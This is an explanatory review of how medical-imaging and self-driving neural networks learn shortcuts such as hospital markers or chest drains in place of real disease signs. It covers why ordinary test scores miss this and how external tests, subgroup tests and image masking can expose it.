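# Checking whether medical and self-driving AI models learn the intended features or artifacts of their data

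## Intended features, artifacts and why ordinary test scores miss the difference

Most AI systems that read medical images or steer cars are neural networks, large mathematical functions with internal settings that are learned from examples. In medicine, an example is usually an image with a label, such as a chest X-ray labeled "pneumonia". Training adjusts the settings to make the network's outputs match the labels as often as possible. The developers then test the finished model on examples they held back from training and report how often it is right.

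A high score on an ordinary test doesn't show what a model's answers depend on. A pneumonia detector may respond to cloudy patches in the lung, or to a metal token that appears on one hospital's scans if that hospital treats most of the pneumonia cases. Researchers have found a real model doing roughly the latter. Both detectors would do well on images from the same hospitals, but only the one that responds to cloudy patches would be useful at a hospital that doesn't use the token.

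### Features, artifacts and shortcuts

An *intended feature* is a property of the input that the designers want the model to base its answer on, such as signs of disease in the lung. An *artifact* is a property of the data that correlates with the right answer because of how the data was collected, and the model should not rely on it. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that relies on an artifact instead of the intended feature.

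Medical images contain many artifacts that a model could learn. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists chest drains, surgeons' ink marks on photographs of skin, and the letters that mark the left and right sides of an X-ray. A chest drain is a tube that treats a collapsed lung, so a drain in the picture usually means that a doctor has already made the diagnosis. A model that finds drains can score very well and still miss the untreated patients.

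Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) did much to popularize the word "shortcut" with *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They argued that many failures researchers had given separate names, such as dataset bias or the "Clever Hans effect" (after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face), had a common form. In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape, because it had relied on location rather than shape.

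### How a hospital links a marker to a disease

A causal graph, in which each arrow means "influences", shows where such a link comes from:

```
hospital  -->  marker   -->  image
hospital  -->  disease  -->  image
               disease  -->  label
```

The hospital determines whether a marker appears on the image. It also affects how common the disease is among the images, since a hospital with a large intensive-care unit receives sicker patients. A factor that influences both the input and the label in this way is a *confounder*. Neither the marker nor the disease causes the other, but the marker can help predict the disease because it indicates which hospital the image came from. Many machine-learning papers call the marker itself the "confounder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, recommends keeping the word for its causal sense, in which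 the confounder here is the hospital.

The arrows are assumptions, and people draw them differently. *CIV-DG* (2026), a method for training models that carry over between hospitals, assumes that the hospital alters the image but has no causal influence on the diagnosis, and adjusts for patients' demographics. The direction of the arrow between image and label can also differ, depending on how the label was made. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. The edit would not change a biopsy result, but it would change a tumour outline that a radiologist drew by looking at the scan. A model trained on such outlines learns to reproduce that way of drawing them, whatever the true anatomy.

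### A worked example

Suppose a group of hospitals supplies images of 1,000 sick and 1,000 healthy patients. A marker appears on 950 of the images of sick patients and 50 of the images of healthy ones. The rule "sick if there is a marker" classifies 950 patients in each group correctly, or 95% overall. Another rule uses the true signs of disease, which are sometimes faint, and gets 85% right. At a new hospital, technicians put the marker on half of the images in each group.

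| | Original hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sick images with the marker | 950 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Healthy images with the marker | 50 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Score of the marker rule | 95% | 50% |
| Score of the disease-sign rule | 85% | 85% |

At the new hospital, the marker rule does no better than chance. Anyone who chose the rule with the higher score at the original hospitals would have chosen the wrong one.

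Medical papers more often report the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, guessing has 0.5, and anything lower means that the model tends to rank the pair the wrong way round. For the marker rule at the original hospitals, only the sick patient has the marker in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of pairs, and the two tie in another 9.5%, so the AUC is 0.9025 + 0.0475 = 0.95. At the new hospital it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Using the AUC at the original hospitals therefore doesn't reveal that the rule depends on the marker.

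### Why this is different from ordinary overfitting

In textbook overfitting, a model fits the peculiarities of individual training cases. In the extreme, it memorises them and does badly on new patients. Developers usually check for this by splitting the data at random, training the model on one part and testing it on the other. A model that has memorised its training cases will do badly on the test.

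A random split does not help detect reliance on the marker. If the developers set aside 400 of the 2,000 images, the held-out set will contain about 200 sick patients, about 190 of them with the marker, and about 200 healthy patients, about 10 of them with it. The marker rule again scores about 95%. The model has never seen these patients, but the rule generalises to them and to anyone else whose image comes from the same mix of hospitals. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) use the phrase "overfitting on shortcuts", which is a fair description, although the usual cure for overfitting does not work here.

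Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the rules a model can learn by which tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on a random held-out sample. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on all three. If every test case comes from the same source as the training cases, the score therefore can't show whether a model has learned the intended rule or a shortcut.

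*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) supports this with experiments on real X-rays. The researchers trained ten models to detect effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. From one model to the next, they strengthened an artificial link between effusion and the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the chest. The AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. The researchers also used an image generator to redraw the same chest from the other direction, and the share of answers that changed as a result rose from 11% to 47% as the link grew stronger. The generator is imperfect, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but the rise is steep and does not show up in the AUC.

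An artifact can even raise a model's test score. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) discarded cases to widen the age gap between patients with and without effusion to 11 years. This made age a better clue to effusion, and the average AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.901.

A shortcut can also lower a model's standard test score without giving anyone a reason to look for it. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) selected training X-rays so that effusion and the patient's sex matched up in 95% of them. Their model had an AUC of 0.79 both on the standard test set and on a set in which sex and effusion were unrelated. On a set that reversed the relationship, its AUC fell to 0.46, worse than guessing. When the same kind of network was trained with the rare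 combinations repeated until they were no longer rare, it reached 0.88, 0.88 and 0.84 on the same three sets. So the shortcut had lowered the AUC on the standard test by 0.09. A developer who saw only the 0.79 would probably have concluded that effusion is hard to detect.

Clinical use may not reveal the mistake either. Castro and colleagues point out that new patients arrive without a confirmed diagnosis, so a hospital often has no quick way to measure how well the model performs.

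### Why training settles on the marker

Training rewards agreement with the labels, which record who is sick but not how to tell. The marker rule is better by that standard because it agrees with the labels more often, at 95% against 85%.

With these numbers, a learner gains nothing by combining the disease signs with the marker. Suppose that the two clues err independently, and take a patient who shows signs of disease but has no marker. This combination occurs in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25% of sick patients and 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of healthy ones. Judging by these data, the patient is more than three times as likely to be healthy, so the best available verdict is "healthy". Even an ideal statistician who knew only these 2,000 images would follow the marker whenever the two clues conflict.

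Shortcuts also have the advantage of being simple, since a marker looks the same every time and pneumonia does not. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this for a small two-layer network. Its inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry alone predicts it. The third entry is the artifact, which equals the label in all but a small fraction of cases. The network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most cases correctly by a wide margin, little error remains to drive further learning, and the true rule stays suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100% on cases where the artifact agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees, even with enough data to learn the true rule had the artifact been absent. The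 proof requires the disagreeing cases to become vanishingly rare as the strings get longer. For a fixed share of exceptions, like the 5% in the marker example, the paper has only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule too, though it also retains the shortcut.

Would more data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer with a formula. They treat training as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost

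L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, N is the number of training cases, and D is the average number of bits per case that the rule wastes through imperfect prediction. A simple shortcut has a low L. If the intended rule predicts better, its lower D eventually pays for its complexity, and the switch comes at

N = (L_intended − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_intended).

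An intended rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves a tenth of a bit per case becomes the better choice under the formula after 10,000 cases. In the marker example it never does, because the marker is both simpler and more predictive, and more images from the same hospitals would only add to its advantage. The formula also allows a network with enough data to replace a sound rule with complicated cues that identify where each case came from. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and their networks switched features in the order it predicts. Handwritten digits are very different from radiology images, but the result is a reason to doubt that more data alone will solve the problem.

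### When people disagree about what is intended

A metal token is clearly an artifact, since no doctor would treat it as evidence of pneumonia. Age and sex are harder to classify because they leave traces all over a medical image and can be real causes of disease.

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, compare two datasets in which a disease is more common in one group of patients than in another. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, the groups differ by age. Older people really are at higher risk, and will be in the clinic too, so a model that ignored age would perform worse. In photographs of skin lesions, the groups differ by race, because some patients had less access to a dermatologist and so never entered the data. A model should not reproduce that difference. Both situations produce the same statistical pattern, so no one can distinguish them using the data alone.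 Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the link between group and disease would persist in an unbiased clinic, which takes medical knowledge and sometimes an ethical judgement.

Brown and colleagues instead count a model's use of age as a shortcut when it makes the model less fair without making it considerably more accurate. Researchers can often recover a patient's age from a network's *internal activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. Brown and colleagues warn that this shows only that the activations contain information about age, not that the diagnosis depends on it.

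*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026), the most recent attempt to settle such a case, removed the traces of age and sex from the activations of six networks that process eye photographs or chest X-rays. Disease detection got worse in every setting. The networks might use age as a stand-in for disease, or the disease might look like ageing. Glaucoma and age, for example, both alter the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, so removing the traces of age would also remove some signs of glaucoma. To distinguish these explanations, Sharma paired sick patients with healthy ones of similar age and, where numbers allowed, the same sex, so that age no longer predicted the diagnosis. On one glaucoma dataset, the removal had reduced AUC by up to 0.09, but among 79 matched pairs the reduction was no longer detectable. Sharma concludes that the networks were using shortcuts.

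By the standard of Jones and colleagues, that conclusion needs one more step. The matched test shows that the model had used age to judge who was likely to be ill, and some use of age may be proper in a clinic where glaucoma does become more common with age. It is suspect here because the dataset was collected from healthy volunteers who were younger than the patients. A test for shortcuts can show which features a model depends on, but someone still has to decide, preferably beforehand, which ones it should depend on.

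### The same problem in cars, and the case for parts

Developers train many self-driving models through *imitation learning*, in which they record human drivers and train a network to reproduce what the driver did next. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) lists imitation learning among the fields where models have learned shortcuts. One well-known artifact is the car's own recent speed, which predicts the driver's next action well without any information about the road.

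The debate about model design has also been most active in driving. An *end-to-end model* is a single network that developers train as a whole, from raw input to final output, such as from pixels to a diagnosis or from camera images to a path for the car. The training doesn't require the steps in between to correspond to anything a person would recognise. The alternative is to build the system from *modules*, sub-models that each have a stated purpose and their own input and output. For example, one module might locate pedestrians and pass their positions to another that plans the route. An engineer can then compare the reported positions with the actual ones before evaluating the car's driving.

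Anyone deciding whether such a system is fit for use therefore needs to know how to tell whether a high-scoring model relies on artifacts. They also need to know whether modules make this easier to detect, or whether an artifact can pass through them just as it passes through a single network.

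## Testing medical models on other hospitals and on subgroups of patients

Before training a diagnostic model, developers can look for artifacts by checking whether anything in the images other than disease predicts the label. After training, they can run an *external test* on data from a source that supplied no training data. They can also run a *subgroup test*, which compares the model's performance on cases with and without a suspected artifact.

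### Checks on the data alone

A simple check is to train a classifier to identify the source of an image. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) did this with four large public collections of chest X-rays, from Boston, Stanford, a US government research hospital in Maryland, and Spain. The study used only images taken from one direction, so the network couldn't use the viewing angle as a clue. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The network correctly identified the source of at least 99.9% of the images from three of the collections and about 90% of those from Stanford. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) ran the same test with several kinds of model and also found that images in large, carefully curated collections contain features that identify their source.

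Those marks give a network a shortcut only if the disease is more common in some sources than in others.

*Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, a September 2026 study of retinal photographs, requires a dataset to pass such checks before training begins. In one check, the researchers shrink each image and compute 22 numbers that don't describe the anatomy, such as the average colour and the share of pixels that aren't black. If a standard classifier can predict the disease from these numbers much better than chance, the dataset fails. All the training images must also come from one source. This removes differences between sources, but the ordinary test then covers only one population and one way of taking the pictures.

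Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built separate detectors for two image artifacts, contrast and sharpness. Both vary with a hospital's machines and software, and neither can be cropped out of an image as a marker can. To build the sharpness detector, the researchers took 46,894 chest X-rays with no abnormal findings, split them at random into two groups, altered the sharpness of one group, and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Because no image showed disease, the network could rely only on sharpness. The researchers built the contrast detector in the same way.

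The researchers called a detector a "certified shortcut detective" only if it passed two tests. Both used X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals during the same months. In the first test, a detector should be unable to separate those two groups, and the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 of guessing. In the second, the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one group's X-rays, and the detectors for the altered property separated the groups perfectly.

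On COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset that computer scientists had compiled, the sharpness detector had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector 0.81. On three datasets that medical professionals had compiled, the figures were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues also trained one COVID-19 model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data, and tested both on those three datasets:

| Training data | AUC on new images from the same dataset | AUC on the three other datasets |
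|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The model with the perfect score was nearly useless on other data. COVIDx probably contains other artifacts, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the drop came from contrast and sharpness. A detector responds only to the artifact its makers thought of. Even if the detector finds that artifact, a particular model may not use it.

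### Beer, beans and knees

Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues at the hospital system Dartmouth Health trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether the patients drank beer or ate refried beans, which an X-ray cannot plausibly show. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the predictions were better than chance and quotes the researchers as denying that the models had found "a hidden truth about beans or beer". A later commentary, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, describes the accuracy for beans as "moderate".

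Dartmouth Health, in its own account of the work, points to differences in X-ray equipment and markers that identify the clinic as possible reasons a network could predict diet from a knee X-ray. If eating habits differ between clinics, the network can use the equipment to predict who eats beans without learning anything about the patient. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, a paper by part of the same team, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) also warn that models may take shortcuts when predicting patients' outcomes from X-rays, and urge researchers to prepare the images carefully.

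Equipment may not be the whole explanation. A knee X-ray also gives some indication of a person's age, sex and weight, which may correlate with drinking beer. The experiment shows that a network can find indirect clues to almost any label, but it doesn't establish which clues the network used. Dartmouth Health reports that when the team tried to remove such clues one by one, the networks learned other hidden patterns, with only a marginal improvement. One network could even learn the year in which an X-ray was taken.

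Anyone who claims to have found a surprising new diagnosis in an image could also test how well the same network predicts whether patients eat beans. If it does nearly as well, its score for the diagnosis isn't much evidence of anything medical.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran what they believed was the first external test of a neural network for reading X-rays. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable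 to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

The researchers pooled the NIH and Mount Sinai data and calculated how well someone could predict pneumonia by ignoring the images and ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. This ranking had an AUC of 0.861 because about 91% of the pooled pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the other images do. If we draw one pneumonia image and one other image at random, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH in 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of pairs. In about another 25%, both images come from the same place and tie. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of about 0.86.

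A network trained on the pooled data had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images. Its AUC was lower on each training source separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The pooled test data include many pairs of patients from different hospitals, and a network that recognises the hospital can rank most of those pairs correctly, but this doesn't help it rank patients within one hospital.

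In Indiana, the network trained on pooled Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.815, higher than networks trained only on Mount Sinai data (0.756) or only on NIH data (0.725). These results don't suggest that pooling harmed the network. Pooling mainly inflated its score on test data from Mount Sinai and NIH.

Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so all the Indiana figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815, for example, runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The researchers found no significant drop in Indiana for the two networks that were each trained on a single source, but with so few cases they could easily have missed one. When they tested these networks on each other's hospitals, where they had far more cases, both did significantly worse than on images from the source they were trained on.

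#### Changing only how common the disease is

Hospitals differ in many ways, so a lower score at a new one doesn't show that the network relied on recognising the hospitals it was trained on. Zech and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that controlled the link between hospital and disease. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two sources. The researchers trained a network on each group, then tested it on new patients from the same mixture and on the Indiana images.

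| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at the NIH | AUC on the same mixture | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The more the rates differed, whichever hospital had the higher one, the better the network scored at its training hospitals. This is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital as a clue, because nothing else about the design changed. The decline in the last column is less certain, since it rests on the same 39 cases and the intervals overlap.

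#### How the network could recognise the hospital

A separate network, trained to identify which hospital system an image came from, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. It responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But the network could still have identified the hospital system if the token had been covered. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that the network was detecting subtle effects of how each hospital takes, processes and compresses its images.

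Using data from only one hospital doesn't help much either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

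### COVID-19 and the worst possible dataset

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on a chest X-ray. The teams often took all the positive images from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so every difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to find out what they used to make their predictions.

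Their first dataset followed the common approach, combining 408 positive images that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their second dataset was meant to be better. Its positive and negative images all came from the Valencia region of Spain, and a single research team had published them. However, the positive images came from several hospitals, while the negative ones came from one hospital at an earlier time.

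Models trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second, Spanish dataset. Models trained on the Spanish data also did well on new images from their own dataset and badly on the other, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected them to be sounder. The two halves of the Spanish dataset came from the same region but were still not similar enough to prevent this.

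The researchers then looked for other explanations of the drop. Simpler networks did no better, so the size of the model didn't cause it. The two datasets may also have defined COVID-19 differently. The images from scientific papers probably showed visible disease, while many Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps normal-looking lungs. When the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the drop remained.

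*Saliency maps*, which show which pixels most influence a model's output, sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows drawn on the published figures, the edges of the image, and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists normally use to recognise COVID-19.

The researchers also trained an image generator to redraw negative X-rays as positive and positive ones as negative. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 models usually gave the redrawn images the opposite label, but because the generator changed several things at once, this doesn't show which of them the models had relied on.

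To test the markers more specifically, the researchers swapped the left-right marker between a positive and a negative image. Because any pasted patch might disturb a network, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison. In the positive image, the new marker cut the model's odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280, more than any random patch did. In the negative image, the new marker multiplied the odds by about a million, and only four of the random patches raised them more. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds by a factor of about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they may not be typical, but they show directly that a marker and the patient's position could change the model's estimate while the lungs stayed the same.

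### Why passing an external test is not proof

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the artifact stops predicting the label at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that some artifacts still predict it. In both their datasets, patients with COVID-19 tended to be positioned differently from those without it. They also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well at a new hospital as at the old one. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model that only recognises men will do better than chance at both.

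They concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the models' performance, because half of it disappeared on the external test and part of the rest could have come from shortcuts that still worked there. This inference is reasonable, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

Some artifacts come from medical practices that are common almost everywhere. Zech and colleagues mention portable scanners, which staff use for the sickest patients. A model could treat the look of a portable X-ray as a sign of pneumonia and do well at many hospitals. Its predictions would then reflect that a patient is very ill, which doctors already knew when they ordered the scan.

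External results can also be erratic. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven kinds of network on each of their four collections and tested them on the other three. Two closely related networks trained on the Stanford data had similar AUCs on that data, 0.816 and 0.831. On the Spanish data, the first network's AUC rose to 0.880 and the second's fell to 0.543. The first network's AUC was only 0.631 on the Boston data, so someone who had tested it only on the Spanish data would have overestimated its robustness.

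### Why failing one can have other causes

A model that uses no shortcuts can still fail an external test if the new hospital has harder cases. Suppose a model uses the same signs of disease at two hospitals, and at both it finds 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. If 80% of the sick patients at the first hospital are severe cases, the model finds 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% of the sick patients there. If only 20% are severe at the second, it finds 67%, solely because the *case mix* is different.

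In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published model designs on 20,515 X-rays from British hospitals. The models did about as well as radiologists on other British patients but poorly on images from a hospital in Granada. They also routinely failed on mild cases and on patients with other lung diseases, so a different mix of patients could have lowered the score in Granada. British images were labelled positive if the patient had a positive swab anywhere from 14 days before the image to 28 days after, while in Granada the limit was 24 hours. The Spanish images also came already cropped and from a single type of scanner. With so many differences, we can't tell from the low score in Granada how much the models depended on artifacts.

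Harkness and colleagues made two extra versions of their Leeds test set to separate some of these causes. They removed patients with other kinds of pneumonia from one version and counted every pneumonia as positive in the other. This varies the case mix while keeping the hospital the same.

Even a perfect model can also appear to get worse at a new hospital if the two hospitals' labels contain different mistakes. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review 120 images from each of the Boston and Stanford collections. Software had labelled these images by reading the original radiology reports. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest, agreement was between 20% and 40%.

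Sometimes a model does badly at a new hospital only because its cut-offs are wrong for that hospital. One network that Rafferty and Rajan trained on the NIH data still ranked patients well in Spain, with an AUC of 0.895. But with the cut-offs chosen at the NIH, it correctly labelled as negative only 9% of the images that lacked a given finding. New cut-offs might fix much of that, but they would not fix a model that had learned to recognise tokens in the images.

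### Chest drains and subgroup tests

Testing a model on subgroups of patients can expose some of the shortcuts that testing it at another hospital misses. The standard example is a model that recognizes pneumothorax by the chest drains doctors use to treat it, since the two appear together on many X-rays at hospitals everywhere. Pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, so patients without a drain most need the model's alert.

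In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues tested a network that reproduced a well-known published model trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set as having a drain or not, and the researchers scored the two groups separately. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated.

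Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the test with networks trained on the Stanford data. They used 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without, and changed only which pneumothorax images they included. The images without pneumothorax never showed a drain.

| Pneumothorax images in the test | AUC on Stanford images | AUC on NIH images |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with drains | 0.81 | 0.74 |
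| None with drains | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is 0.08 at Stanford and about 0.16 at the NIH. So the drains still helped the network at a hospital outside its training data, and an ordinary external test that included many images with drains would have overstated its performance. Training on six times as many images raised the scores but did not eliminate the difference.

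A gap between subgroups doesn't prove that the model relies on the artifact, because one group's cases may be harder to diagnose. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report a network that found 98.1% of all hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, and no artifact is needed to explain that gap. Patients with drains might likewise be easier to diagnose because their lung collapses are larger and more obvious.

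*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) helps decide between these explanations. It reports that models gave images with drains a higher probability of pneumothorax whether or not the patient had one. If drains merely appeared with more obvious collapses, they should not raise the probability for patients without a collapse. The pattern held for both sexes and in more than one dataset, which strongly suggests that the models were responding to the drain or to something that closely accompanies it.

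### What a subgroup test needs

Someone has to suspect that drains affect the model's results before they can test for it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare several ways to find subgroups where a model may fail. Experts can list the important ones in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. A radiologist can look through the model's errors, which is how the drains were found, but may overlook a rare pattern. Software can also group images by the network's internal activations and identify groups with many errors. When the researchers tried this on the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, against 84% in the low-error group, so someone examining the groups would probably have noticed the difference. The same method found nothing useful in a dataset of bone X-rays.

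*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason automatic grouping can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant differences in how images were made, so two kinds of image may produce similar activations even though the network makes more mistakes on one of them.

The test also requires every image to be labelled for the suspected feature. Hospitals routinely record age and sex, but few datasets record chest drains, and almost none record image sharpness. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to make sure that a test set includes the information needed to identify its subgroups. Adding this information later takes work, but it doesn't always require a specialist. Two data science students with no background in medical imaging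 taught themselves to recognise drains and labelled Stanford images independently. They discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle, until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains.

Each subgroup also needs enough cases for a precise estimate. If a model finds 16 of 20 cases in a subgroup, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. With 160 of 200, it runs from about 74% to 85%. Some published subgroup results are based on very few cases. Rafferty and Rajan report an AUC of 0.682 for patients under 40 in the Spanish collection and 0.966 for those aged 40 to 64. Both figures are averages over six labels, including pneumothorax. The researchers had only 48 pneumothorax images from that collection and set aside a tenth of the data for testing, so they tested on about five pneumothorax images from patients of all ages. Only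 6% of the patients were under 40. The model may well be worse for young people, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

Even large subgroups may differ in more than the suspected artifact. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, adjusts for the relationships among race, age, breast density and type of abnormality. After this adjustment, it found no significant link between race or density and missed abnormalities, but misses were still more likely for one type of abnormality, a distortion of the breast's normal structure. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem by selecting test cases so that every demographic group has the same mixture of findings and labels.

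This kind of matching works only for recorded properties. Patients with a drain may differ from patients without one in ways that no dataset lists. DeGrave and colleagues avoided this problem in their marker swaps by comparing each X-ray with an altered copy of itself.

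## Changing the input or the training to see what a medical model uses

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing only that feature and seeing whether the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this with their marker swaps. The test is conclusive only if the researchers changed nothing else by accident and the altered image is ordinary enough that the model processes it like any other.

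### Hiding the organ

The simplest change is to cover part of the image. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) made four altered versions of each of 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public Spanish collection. One version blacked out the lungs along their outline, and another blacked out a whole rectangle around them. The other two kept only the lungs or only the rectangle. The researchers trained separate networks on the originals and on each altered version, then tested every network on all five sets of images.

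Networks trained and tested on X-rays without the rectangle still had AUCs of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.60. The margins of an X-ray therefore contain a good deal of information about the diagnosis. This doesn't show that an ordinary network uses them, because these networks had nothing else to learn from.

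The networks trained on complete X-rays provide better evidence on that point. They did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs, where their AUCs for effusion and pneumonia were close to or below 0.5.

However, these networks had never seen lungs on a black background, which may account for part of the low score. A tight mask may also remove real signs of disease, such as some of the effusion that collects around the lungs. Scores rose considerably when the researchers kept the whole rectangle, which suggests that the networks were using something near the lungs, and some of that may have been fluid.

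Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to read 75 of the images. The images with hidden lungs included 35 cases of disease, of which the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when a mask covers only the lungs. The networks were evidently using something the resident could not. But the resident had no other information about the patients and also struggled with complete X-rays, so the comparison is only suggestive.

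To account for the strangeness of a masked image, researchers can also hide an equally large region elsewhere. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, using boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings. If a black box over the finding changes a model's answers no more often than one in the corner, the model probably isn't relying on the finding.

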